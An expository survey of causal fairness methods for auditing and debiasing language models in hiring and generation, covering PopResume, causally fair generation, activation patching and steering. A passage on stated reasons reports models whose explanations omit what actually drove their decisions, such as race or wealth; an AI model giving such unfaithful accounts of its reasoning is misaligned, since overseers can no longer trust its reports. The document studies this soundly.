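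A null result also applies only to the prompt that produced it. Gao and colleagues gave the models a company name, job title, location and date, but no job description, and turned off written reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details in hiring prompts revealed biases that simpler prompts did not. GPT-5.4-mini's neutrality in a one-word test is therefore weak evidence that a hiring system using the model would be neutral.

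### The objection that race cannot be changed alone

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the comparison itself. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is a social status, produced by a history that includes slavery and segregation, and that it shapes how people interpret everything else about a person. On this view, two applications that differ in race are not otherwise identical. For example, a degree from Howard University, a historically Black institution, means something different under a White-sounding name. Her objection is not that changing someone's race is impractical, since researchers can always change a name on a form. She also argues that calling an action discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so nobody can detect discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair.

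Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct a similar argument at causal graphs. Analysts who use these graphs assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this with estimating the effect of being Catholic while holding constant belief in the resurrection and attendance at Mass, which are part of what being Catholic means rather than results of it. Their main example is graduate admission to Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of men and 35% of women got in. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Causal analysts usually treat the choice of department as a mediator. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of some subjects with men is part of what sex means socially, so there is no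 separate "sex" with a direct effect to measure.

This objection weakens the propagated counterfactual more than it weakens the name swap. Anna's eight years came from an equation that treats sex as a separate cause of lost experience. A name swap can show that a model's answer changed when the name did without such an equation. Researchers still dispute whether to call this an effect of race. Kusner and colleagues describe a randomised name as an intervention on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it, and regard "race" as shorthand for many narrower changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question the common step from an effect of perceived race to a finding of discrimination, which can decide court cases.

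*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that race can be a cause even though it is socially constructed. The paper compares race to colour. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, redness causes the pecking, even though an experimenter can make an object red only by making it a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet. Similarly, one can change race only by changing some of the things that constitute it, such as a name.

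The framework uses two causal models, a detailed one with shades or names and a simpler one with colours or races. An alignment assigns each detailed value to a value in the simpler model, for example crimson to red. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the detailed value and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then making the change in the simpler model. For a name audit, strict consistency would require all the Black names to have the same effect. An auditor can check this by reporting the effect of each name along with the average. If a few names account for the whole gap, the language models may be responding to something other than race.

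To choose an alignment, the analyst must also state what counts as part of race. A fair comparison changes a degree from Howard University along with the name if the degree counts as part of race, but keeps it if the degree is a separate qualification. Mossé and colleagues do not think the mathematics can settle this, and they expect people with different moral views to choose different alignments and disagree about whether an employer has discriminated.

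## Separating justified from unjustified paths in a disparity

An employer whose screening model scores women lower than men may argue that the women who applied had less experience. Swapping applicants' names cannot test this explanation. The explanation does not justify the gap under counterfactual fairness, but American employment law sometimes allows it as a defense.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, describe how this distinction works under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A practice that looks neutral but harms one group has a disparate impact. The plaintiff must show a gap in outcomes, and the employer can then defend it by showing that it results from job-related criteria, such as a skill the work requires. This defence, called business necessity, does not cover gaps that result from stand-ins for group membership, such as a name or an address. Yu and colleagues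 call the use of such stand-ins redlining.

The size of the gap therefore does not settle the case. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, illustrate this with a simplified model of admissions to Berkeley. Half of the women apply to science departments, and so does a share 0.5 + λ of the men. A woman who applies to the humanities has a 10% chance of admission. Applying to science adds β to this chance, and being a man adds α. The gap between men's and women's admission rates is then

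α + λβ

If λ = 0.2, β = 0.7 and α = 0, the university admits 59% of men and 45% of women, and the whole gap comes from the choice of department. If instead λ = 0 and α = 0.14, the admission rates are the same, but the whole gap comes from favouring men.

### The standard fairness model

To divide a gap into its causes, Plečko and Bareinboim use a template called the standard fairness model. The analyst sorts the variables into four groups:

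- X, the protected attribute, such as sex or race.
- Z, the confounders, which X does not affect but which may share a hidden cause with it. Age is a common example.
- W, the mediators, which X may affect, such as education.
- Y, the outcome, such as a score.

X can influence Y directly or through W, and Z can influence both W and Y. The template is easier to fill in than a full causal graph because the analyst doesn't need to know how the variables within a group affect one another. However, the analyst has to assume that hidden common causes link only X and Z.

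Let Y(x₁) be the outcome an applicant would have with X = x₁, and let W(x₀) be the mediators the same applicant would have with X = x₀. The effects of changing X from x₀ to x₁ are:

- Total effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Direct effect = E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]
- Indirect effect = E[Y(x₁)] − E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Both contain the term Y(x₁, W(x₀)), the outcome of an applicant who belongs to one group but has the qualifications she would have had in the other. Nobody can observe this outcome, but under the assumptions above, analysts can estimate its average from ordinary data:

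E[Y(x₁)] = Σ_z E[Y | x₁, z] P(z)

E[Y(x₁, W(x₀))] = Σ_z Σ_w E[Y | x₁, w, z] P(w | x₀, z) P(z)

The first line is backdoor adjustment for the confounders. The second line uses the same weights P(z), but within each value of z it combines the scores of group x₁ with the mediators of group x₀.

Only some mediators are legitimate, so Yu and colleagues split W into job-related qualifications B and demographic proxies R. The effects through B and R together make up the indirect effect. Each is a path-specific effect, meaning the part of a causal effect that travels along chosen paths in the graph.

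### A total that hides a direct advantage

Suppose a model scores applicants from a majority (X = 0) and a minority (X = 1) according to these equations, with invented numbers and noise that averages zero:

- Years of experience: B := 8 − 2X + U_B
- Name and address: R := X + U_R, where a higher value suggests the minority more strongly
- Score: Y := 0.5X + B − 0.5R

Applicants state their group on the form, and the model adds half a point to minority applicants' scores. The table shows where the average scores come from.

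| Applicant | From the form | From experience | From name and address | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Minority | 0.5 | 6 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Minority, with the majority's experience, names and addresses | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 8.5 |

The total effect is 6 − 8 = −2. The direct effect is 8.5 − 8 = +0.5, and the indirect effect is 6 − 8.5 = −2.5, of which −2 runs through experience and −0.5 through name and address.

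The model uses group membership twice, in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel. The total therefore equals the effect through experience, and the employer could say that experience accounts for the entire gap. But a minority applicant who leaves the question on the form blank loses half a point for her name and address without receiving the bonus that would offset it. The bonus may also be unlawful, because a separate doctrine, disparate treatment, prohibits using the protected attribute in the decision.

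Suppose minority applicants are also a year younger on average, and each year of age adds a year of experience. Minority applicants then score three points lower on average. Adjusting for age brings the estimate back to −2, because the third point comes from the age difference rather than from belonging to the minority.

In this example the effects add up. If experience counted less for applicants with minority names, the effect through experience would depend on which names the applicants had. Yu and colleagues therefore calculate each effect twice, once for each group, with the other mediators as they would be in that group, and average the two results. If an applicant's address affects their education, Yu and colleagues count the path from address through education to the score as redlining.

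### PopResume

To measure effects that run through qualifications, Yu and colleagues built 60,884 résumés in which qualifications differ between groups roughly as they do among American workers. The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. The researchers made them in four steps:

1. Sample employed people aged 18 to 44 from a large census survey, with their sex, race, age, state and education.
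2. Predict each person's years of work experience from a second survey that follows people over time, and add random variation.
3. Draw a first name that fits the person's sex and age from official birth records, and a surname that fits their race from the census.
4. Turn the profile into a résumé by fixed rules, with fictional schools and employers, so that no other feature differs systematically between groups.

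Four language models scored the text of the résumés from 0 to 100 for fit with a job description. Four vision-language models, which also accept images, scored pictures of the same résumés with and without a computer-generated photo of the applicant. Five occupations, three formats, two protected attributes and four models per format made 120 cases.

The estimates rely on two prediction models. The first predicts the score from the information about the applicant, so it can estimate the score for a man with the qualifications typical of women, for example. The second predicts the applicant's group, and its predictions are used to weight applicants so that a sample of men resembles the women in qualifications. The estimator starts from the first model's predictions and uses the weights to correct their errors. It is called doubly robust because the remaining bias depends on the product of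 the two models' errors, which is small if either model is accurate. Yu and colleagues fitted both models on four fifths of the data, applied them to the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth.

They describe five patterns, some of which can occur together. The table gives an example of each, using disparities between men and women. Positive numbers favour men, and an asterisk marks an estimate whose 95% interval includes zero.

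| Pattern | Cases | Example | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Name and address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect although the résumé does not state or show the attribute | 49 of 80 | GPT-4o-mini, nurses | 0.23 | 1.89 | −0.41* | −1.25 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers | −0.03* | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, teachers | 0.98 | 0.09* | 0.83 | 0.05* |
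| Name and address only | 6 of 120 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, nurses, with photo | 0.29 | −0.14* | −0.18* | 0.60 |
| Qualifications and name or address | 53 of 120 | Llama-3.1-8B, software developers | 1.19 | −0.11* | 2.76 | −1.46 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers resemble the worked example. Men gained 1.63 points through their qualifications and lost about as much along the other two paths. Men and women would therefore have received almost the same average score, and an audit based on the total would have missed these offsetting effects.

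The direct effects are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred an applicant's sex or race from clues such as the name and then used it directly. But by their own definitions, an effect that reaches the model through the name is redlining rather than a direct effect. A text résumé reveals the applicant's sex only through variables the researchers classified as mediators, so the true direct effect of sex should be zero.

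This is probably because they simplified the variables before estimating the effects. For example, they sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, with a cut-off at 75%. If a model responds to the difference between a name that is 76% male and one that is 99% male, the estimator will assign that response to the direct path. Few men have typically female names, which makes the two paths even harder to separate. For Mistral-7B and construction labourers, the estimated direct effect favoured women by 2.43 points and the effect through name and address favoured men by 2.43. A model would be unlikely to react to the same clue in two opposite ways, so the figure of 49 cases probably overstates direct discrimination.

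A photo shows the model an applicant's sex even without the name. For construction labourers, InternVL2-8B's direct effect in favour of men was 0.14 points without photos and 7.36 with them. The direct effect was noticeably larger with photos in 8 of Yu and colleagues' 20 comparisons, but for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the same occupation it fell from 2.96 to 0.44. The image generator may also have varied hairstyles or glasses along with sex.

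InternVL2-8B's total effect with photos was 7.16 points, and none of the other 119 total effects was larger than 4.3. The next largest came from Mistral-7B, which favoured non-White accountants. This is consistent with the preference for Black names that Gao and colleagues found in several newer models. Nobody knows the true effects, so we cannot tell from these results how accurate the estimates are. Yu and colleagues suggest testing the method on models with a planted bias.

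### When the model invents the qualifications

A résumé screener only produces the score, while the applicants' education and experience come from the outside world. A model that writes a story about a person may also make up the education and income, and its assumptions about these can differ from reality. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, measures this with the formula

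Σ_z Σ_w P(y | x, w, z) P(w | x′, z) P(z | x″)

The three values of X can differ, so the group can be chosen separately for each path. Each probability can come from either a survey or the language model. Plečko starts with survey data for every probability, then switches to the model's probabilities one part at a time, first for the outcome, then for the mediators and finally for the confounders. To get the model's probabilities, he has it write stories about people with given attributes and uses a second language model to extract the missing attributes from the text.

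Because he compared raw gaps, he needed a third component besides the direct and indirect effects. This is the spurious effect, the part of a gap that comes from confounders, such as a difference in age between the groups. He estimated all three effects for ten open-weight models, using gaps by race in marijuana use and diabetes, and by sex in low income.

In the survey, Black and Hispanic respondents were less likely than White respondents to use marijuana every month. The direct effect was −3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.8. When Gemma 3 27B supplied the education, income and marijuana use, the direct effect was +4.3 points, with a margin of 2.9. Qwen 3.5 27B reversed both the direct and indirect effects on diabetes. In reality, they raise the risk for Black and Hispanic people by 5.7 and 2.7 points, but in the model's stories they lowered it by 1.8 and 6.3 points.

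Of the effects that disadvantage women or minorities in reality, the models reversed 7% to 44% and exaggerated 15% to 44%, depending on the model. Models from the same developer were no more alike in this respect than models from different developers. Llama 3 8B, for example, was closer to Ministral 3 8B than to the larger Llama.

### Causally Fair Generation

Even a model that matched the surveys perfectly would reproduce the gaps in society. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, propose a method that lets the user decide which parts of a gap to keep. In their main example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. She supplies sex and age and asks for education, employment and salary. She wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but she accepts differences that run through education. The method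 works as follows:

1. A language model lists the variables that the request supplies and those it asks for.
2. The software estimates how these variables occur together in a real population, using survey data. Okanović and colleagues call this population grounding.
3. The user approves a causal graph, which comes from a library or from a language model's proposal.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and which variables count as a business necessity. A path from sex is exempt if it passes through at least one of these variables.
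5. The software changes the survey data to remove the chosen effects. The result is a "fair world".
6. The software draws a profile from the fair world and puts it in the prompt as a set of fixed facts. The language model writes a story around them, and a check confirms that the story states them correctly.

If the analyst exempts education, she keeps the path from sex through education to salary and the longer path from sex through education and then employment to salary, but removes the path through employment that bypasses education. She can't always exempt employment alone, because education affects employment and the data may not show how much of the effect through employment began with education. To be sure that the data suffice, she must also exempt every generated variable that sex affects and that directly affects an exempt one.

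In step 5, the software keeps each person's rank. For example, to remove the direct effect of sex on salary, it takes a woman who earns more than 70% of women with her age, education and job, and gives her the salary that exceeds 70% of comparable men's. This assumes that she would have had the same rank among men if she were a man, which no data can confirm.

Removing every effect of sex takes less. Let x₀ be the reference group, here men. In the fair world,

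P_fair(y | x, z) = P(y | x₀, z)

so fictional women have the education, employment and salaries of real men of the same age. Choosing women as the reference group would close the gap too, but at women's lower salaries. The mathematics does not say which to choose.

Language models also accept questions that run against the causal order. The analyst might supply a salary and ask for the person's sex. Suppose women make up half of all 40-year-olds but only 30% of those who earn over $100,000 (the numbers are invented). A generator that matched the population would make 30% of these high earners women. Okanović and colleagues move to the fair world first and apply the question there. If the user has removed all effects of sex, salary no longer provides any evidence about it:

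P_fair(x | z, y) = P(x | z)

Half of the high earners in the stories would then be women.

Okanović and colleagues prove both formulas for the case where the user removes every effect of X and exempts nothing. The proof assumes that the causal graph is right, and in practice the estimated population must also be accurate. The proof covers only people with the same Z, so if the women in the analyst's prompts are younger than the men, their fictional salaries may still be lower on average. If the analyst supplies a real woman's education and asks only for her salary, the education already reflects any effect of sex, so the profile mixes the real world with the fair one. The analyst can fix this by replacing the education as well.

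### Results with four models

Okanović and colleagues tested the method on three American surveys and on a synthetic population with known equations. Before removing anything, they checked how closely the stories reproduced the gaps in the reference population. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for the last variable in each causal order, such as salary.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for reasoning | Prompt listing the correct probabilities | Causally Fair Generation |
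|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.25 | 7.62 | 1.74 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3-8B | 4.14 | 8.92 | 12.42 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.06 | 2.19 | 1.83 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 8.45 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 0.66 |

The third column shows that a model given the correct probabilities may still write stories that don't follow them. A model that writes one story at a time has to choose a value in each, and it may choose the most likely value too often.

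When Okanović and colleagues removed all effects, the average gap in the last variable fell from 6.56 points to 0.54. The 95% interval for the remaining gap included zero in all 20 comparisons (five outcomes for each of four models). The models behaved alike because the software rather than the language model chose the attributes. The stories repeated 98.7% to 99.99% of the chosen values, so these results mostly confirm that the models can follow instructions.

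The model fills in everything outside the list of variables. In one published example, a story generated with all effects of sex on salary removed, Martha works part-time as a library assistant and enjoys gardening. The software had set her sex, age, education, employment status and salary, and the model added the library job and the gardening. Stereotypes could survive in such details, although a single story cannot prove that they do, and Okanović and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee that stereotypes are absent.

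The test with an exemption was less successful. In the synthetic population, women were 9.27 percentage points more likely than men to earn under $50,000. The direct effect contributed 6.65 points and the indirect effect 6.96, while an age difference between the sexes offset 4.34, so removing only the contribution of age would widen the gap to about 13.6 points. Okanović and colleagues exempted education and removed everything else, which left a gap of 4.15 points, though they note that this may include effects the method should have removed. When they tried to remove only the direct effect, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained, which the exemption for education cannot explain.

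### Who decides which paths are justified

Both studies leave the user to make the moral judgment about which paths are justified. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) connects that judgment to the choice between two fairness standards. Statistical parity requires equal average predictions for every group, while predictive parity requires a given prediction to mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. Researchers had proved that these standards generally conflict. Plečko and Bareinboim place them on a single spectrum, where a system's position depends on which paths count as a business necessity. Two people who disagree about the right standard may therefore be disagreeing about whether, say, education is a fair criterion.

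PopResume treats education as justified in all five occupations, including construction labour, but a court might disagree. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the US Supreme Court rejected an employer's high-school diploma requirement because the employer had not shown that the jobs needed it. If education were not a valid criterion for construction labourers, part of the effect that PopResume assigns to qualifications would be unjustified. Yu and colleagues describe their division of the variables as one option among several and allow auditors to regroup them.

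A justified path may also carry some disparity that is not justified. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes a predicted score from the decision made by applying a cut-off to it. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted success rate of 51% and everyone in another has 49%. A cut-off of 50% turns this two-point difference into acceptance for everyone in the first group and rejection for everyone in the second. Under what the paper calls weak business necessity, an employer may defend only the difference in scores, while strong business necessity also covers the extra gap created by the cut-off.

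### Wrong graphs and other populations

Even people who agree on what is fair may draw different causal graphs. Plečko and Bareinboim list a postcode among their examples of confounders, while Yu and colleagues treat the address as a mediator. A gap that comes from where people live is not an effect of race if location is a confounder, but it is redlining, an effect of race, if location is a mediator. The data are not always enough to determine which graph is right.

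Okanović and colleagues tested whether language models could supply the graph. They gave each model only the variable names and the protected attribute for 12 situations, each in five different orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reproduced the reference graph exactly in 85% of its answers, compared with 60% for Gemma 4-31B, 58% for Qwen3.8-27B, 23% for Qwen3-4B and 12% for Llama 3-8B. These figures measure agreement with graphs that the researchers wrote or reviewed themselves and describe as assumptions, not as the only correct graphs.

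Some of Astra's disagreements with the reference graph were reasonable. In one situation, a website removes posts and the protected attribute is the author's language. In the reference graph, message content is a mediator, because people may say different things in different languages. In three of five answers, Astra treated it as a confounder, which makes sense if "content" means a topic the author had in mind before choosing any words. If a user removes all direct and indirect effects of language but leaves spurious ones, any gap that comes from differences in content disappears under the reference graph but remains under Astra's.

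The choice of population matters even when the causal graph is right. PopResume's fictional applicants resemble people who already work in the occupation. If employers have long held women to a higher standard, the women who got in may be better qualified than those who apply, and the estimated effect through qualifications will be wrong for real applicants. That effect also varies from firm to firm. In the worked example, a firm whose minority applicants had as much experience as the rest would find a total effect of zero, using the same scoring rule that produced a two-point gap elsewhere.

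## Finding and removing a protected attribute inside the model

The audits described so far change a model's input and measure its output. A researcher with access to the weights can also look for the parts of the network through which an applicant's sex or race affects the answer, and then alter those parts.

Some causal quantities are easier to obtain inside a network than outside it. PopResume could only estimate direct and indirect effects, because they depend on outcomes that nobody can observe. In a network, the code and weights give the equation for every internal value. A researcher can therefore keep the input fixed, set one neuron to the value it would have had with a different input, and compute the output exactly.

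### Activation patching

Researchers call this technique activation patching. To find out why a model expects "she" after "The nurse said that", a researcher would do the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the output. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on a changed sentence, such as "The man said that", and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but replace one activation with its saved value from the changed run. The model recomputes everything that depends on this activation.
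4. Subtract the clean run's output from the patched run's output.

If the output barely changes, patching that activation alone does little to turn the answer for "nurse" into the answer for "man". Repeating the procedure for every part of the network shows which parts carry the difference between the two answers.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, used such patches to study gender bias in GPT-2. They treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between the text and the prediction. (An attention head determines how much the model draws on each earlier word.) Their measure of bias was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their example, this ratio was 0.14 after "The nurse said that" and 13.1 after "The man said that", so the total effect of the change was

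13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The indirect effect through a neuron uses the same formula with the ratio from the patched run. If patching one neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect would be 1. The direct effect comes from the opposite patch, in which the model processes the sentence about the man with the neuron set to its value from the sentence about the nurse.

For the neurons, Vig and colleagues used 2,873 sentences about 169 professions. For the attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared a continuation that fits the nurse ("was caring") with one that fits the farmer ("was screaming"). In the changed version of the sentence, "he" replaced "she".

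In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 attention heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. Patching 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching every neuron, but most of that 4% were in the first two layers. A network with random weights showed much smaller effects, so the bias came from training.

The total effect reflects the ordinary meaning of "man" as well as stereotyping. A model without stereotypes would have a ratio of 1 after "nurse" but should still predict "he" after "man". If its ratio after "man" were 13.1, its total effect would be 12.1. Some of the neurons that Vig and colleagues found may therefore encode this ordinary meaning, which might partly explain why so many were in the layers closest to the individual words. When the researchers replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of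 "they", the important neurons were spread over most of the network.

### Estimating a direction and removing it

Patching requires a second version of every input, so to remove an attribute from new texts, developers usually look for a direction in the model's activations instead. The activations at one layer form a vector with thousands of dimensions. The developer averages these vectors over texts about one group, subtracts the average for another group, and scales the difference to length 1 to get the direction u. The projection ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far an activation vector v extends along u.

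There are three common ways to use the direction while the model is running:

- Steering adds a multiple of u to the activations, which pushes every text towards one group.
- Ablation sets the projection to zero.
- Affine editing sets the projection to b, the midpoint between the two groups' averages.

The formula for affine editing is

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

Suppose the average projection is 7 for résumés with White names and 5 for those with Black names. Affine editing sets both to 6, a change of 1 on average. Ablation sets both to 0, which may be far from anything the later layers normally receive.

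### Directions that pick up the content of the examples

The direction also captures any other difference between the two sets of texts. If most applications with White names were for engineering jobs and most with Black names were for nursing jobs, the direction would mix race with occupation. Using the same texts for both groups and changing only the name removes this confounding.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models*, argue that the content shared by a matched pair of sentences can confound the activation direction estimated from the pair. One earlier method estimated a direction from "I love talking about weddings" and "I hate talking about weddings". The sentences differ by only one word, but the model has learned to associate weddings with happiness, so the shared words also push the activations toward positive sentiment.

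Whether this distorts the result depends on how the words combine. Suppose that "love" adds 2 to a sentiment score, "hate" subtracts 2 and "weddings" adds 1. The sentences then score 3 and −1. The difference is 4, the same as it would be without "weddings", because a fixed contribution from the content cancels out. If scores could not rise above 2.5, however, the difference would be 3.5, and a more negative topic would give a different result. Since the researcher chooses both parts of the sentence, this is an interaction between them rather than confounding in the usual sense. As evidence, Chu and colleagues show that a classifier assigns positive or negative directions to neutral prompts. This confirms that the content has an influence, but not that the influence remains after the subtraction.

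LLMGuardrail retrains selected layers with two objectives: keeping the model's output the same, and preventing a second network from predicting from the shared words whether the output will have the desired attribute. The developer then estimates the direction from the retrained layers. On prompts about minority groups, this reduced Llama 2-7B's toxic responses from 43.6% to 13.0%, compared with 25.4% without the second objective. On requests for harmful content, toxic responses fell from 34.4% to 19.2%, and leaving out the second objective made little difference (21.3%).

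The improvement on the first set came from refusals, which rose from 54.7% to 86.3%. Of the answers the model still gave, about 95% were toxic, almost the same share as before. The study's test of social bias averages sentiment over all prompts, so it cannot show whether the model treated groups differently.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied affine editing to hiring decisions. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another ruled out both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

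With simple prompts, the four open models that Karvonen and Marks tested had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. They then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Gaps by sex were generally smaller and favoured women. The gaps were in the same directions with details about General Motors and Palantir.

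The gaps also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the three commercial models had to write a short justification before answering, the racial gap disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in this test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The gap also varied with the choice of anti-bias instruction, reaching 15 points in some combinations. Because every prompt contained such an instruction, these results show that the instructions failed to prevent bias, but not how much bias there would have been without them.

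Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps. When they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same size, and the cause remains unknown.

The internal edit used directions for race and sex estimated from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. Each direction was divided by the typical variation of each activation, and the edit was applied at every layer and token. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5 points.

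The edit also worked when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory), and the models favoured applicants from the Black institutions. The colleges could also signal prestige or region, but an edit based on race in unrelated texts reduced the gap, which supports the idea that the models were inferring race. Applying the edit also determines whether a degree from Howard counts as part of race or as a separate qualification, even though no one has chosen between the two.

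The table shows how the edit affected the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, and the share of applicants invited to interview under realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Invited before | Invited after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
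| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The models lost little knowledge, except for Gemma-3 12B. Ablation, the cruder edit, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. With simple prompts, affine editing changed the share of invited applicants by at most 1.8 percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes under realistic prompts mainly to the correction of bias. This correction is unlikely to explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point increase. Even if the gaps by race and by sex were each 12 points, the largest average gap they report, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would add only about 12 points. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards all applicants. An employer would need to check the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap.

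These tests covered one occupational field, two racial groups and two sexes, and the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Stated reasons and measured effects

Checking the model's justifications for signs of bias would be a simpler safeguard, but Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex when they searched the justifications from conditions with significant gaps, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, writing out its reasoning, made different decisions depending on the applicant's identity. In one pair, it accepted Tamika Williams, saying that her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government.

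Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a general test for such mismatches. It compares the effect of each concept in a question with how often the model cites that concept:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the candidates' ages or sexes.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The model under study answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
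4. The concept's causal effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the changed and original questions. This measure is zero if the answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.
5. The effect implied by the explanations is the share of them that cite the concept as an influence.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two effects across concepts, so a perfect score is 1. Matton and colleagues pool information across questions with a statistical model, because 50 answers to one question give a noisy estimate.

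One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who volunteer for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model is then asked who is incompetent. The table gives each concept's effect and, in brackets, the share of explanations that cite it.

| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 (100%) | 0.03 (100%) | 0.03 (55%) |
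| The event | 0.04 (2%) | 0.03 (0%) | 0.03 (0%) |
| The men's wealth | 0.28 (2%) | 0.64 (0%) | 0.03 (10%) |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o never cited wealth in its explanations, though wealth had by far the largest effect on its answers. It almost always answered that the question could not be settled, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. They infer that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgments when a social group is mentioned, and that its explanations left this out.

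On this question, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich. Its explanations almost never cited wealth, but it still scored well because they cited the other influential concept. A model can therefore score well even when its explanations omit the kind of influence that matters most for fairness.

Over 30 questions about social groups, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, but the uncertainty intervals overlap too much to support a firm ranking. On 30 medical exam questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts. If a question mentions both a disease and a drug used only for that disease, deleting either one leaves the information in the question, so both can appear unimportant.

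### Combining the steps in a model for tables

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, combine patching, mediation analysis and steering in one procedure. They propose it for transformers in general, the type of network behind language models, but tested it only on TabPFN v2, which makes predictions from tables of data and is not a language model. They used one dataset on urinary tract infections in children and another, COMPAS, on reoffending by defendants in Florida.

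The researchers created counterfactual records in two ways, which correspond to the two versions of Anna's application. The first changed only the person's race. In the second, Llama 3 8B also changed any other features it classified as effects of race. The researchers discarded 32% of Llama's records for the infection data and 23% for COMPAS because those records violated a causal structure estimated from the data.

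To find where the network processed race, they switched off each of its 12 layers in turn and measured how much less the predictions changed with race. The largest reduction, from layer 10, was only 1.6%, but they still chose this layer for steering. The steering vector was the difference between the layer's activations for the original and counterfactual records. The table shows how adding this vector changed accuracy and the total effect of race on the predicted probability, both in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change in accuracy that was not significant.

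| Source of the vector | Infection data: effect of race | Infection data: accuracy | COMPAS: effect of race | COMPAS: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection data, only race changed | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| COMPAS, only race changed | −12.5 | −1.0* | +16.5 | −2.5* |
| Infection data, Llama's records | −2.1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| COMPAS, Llama's records | −8.8 | 0 | −4.6 | −0.6* |

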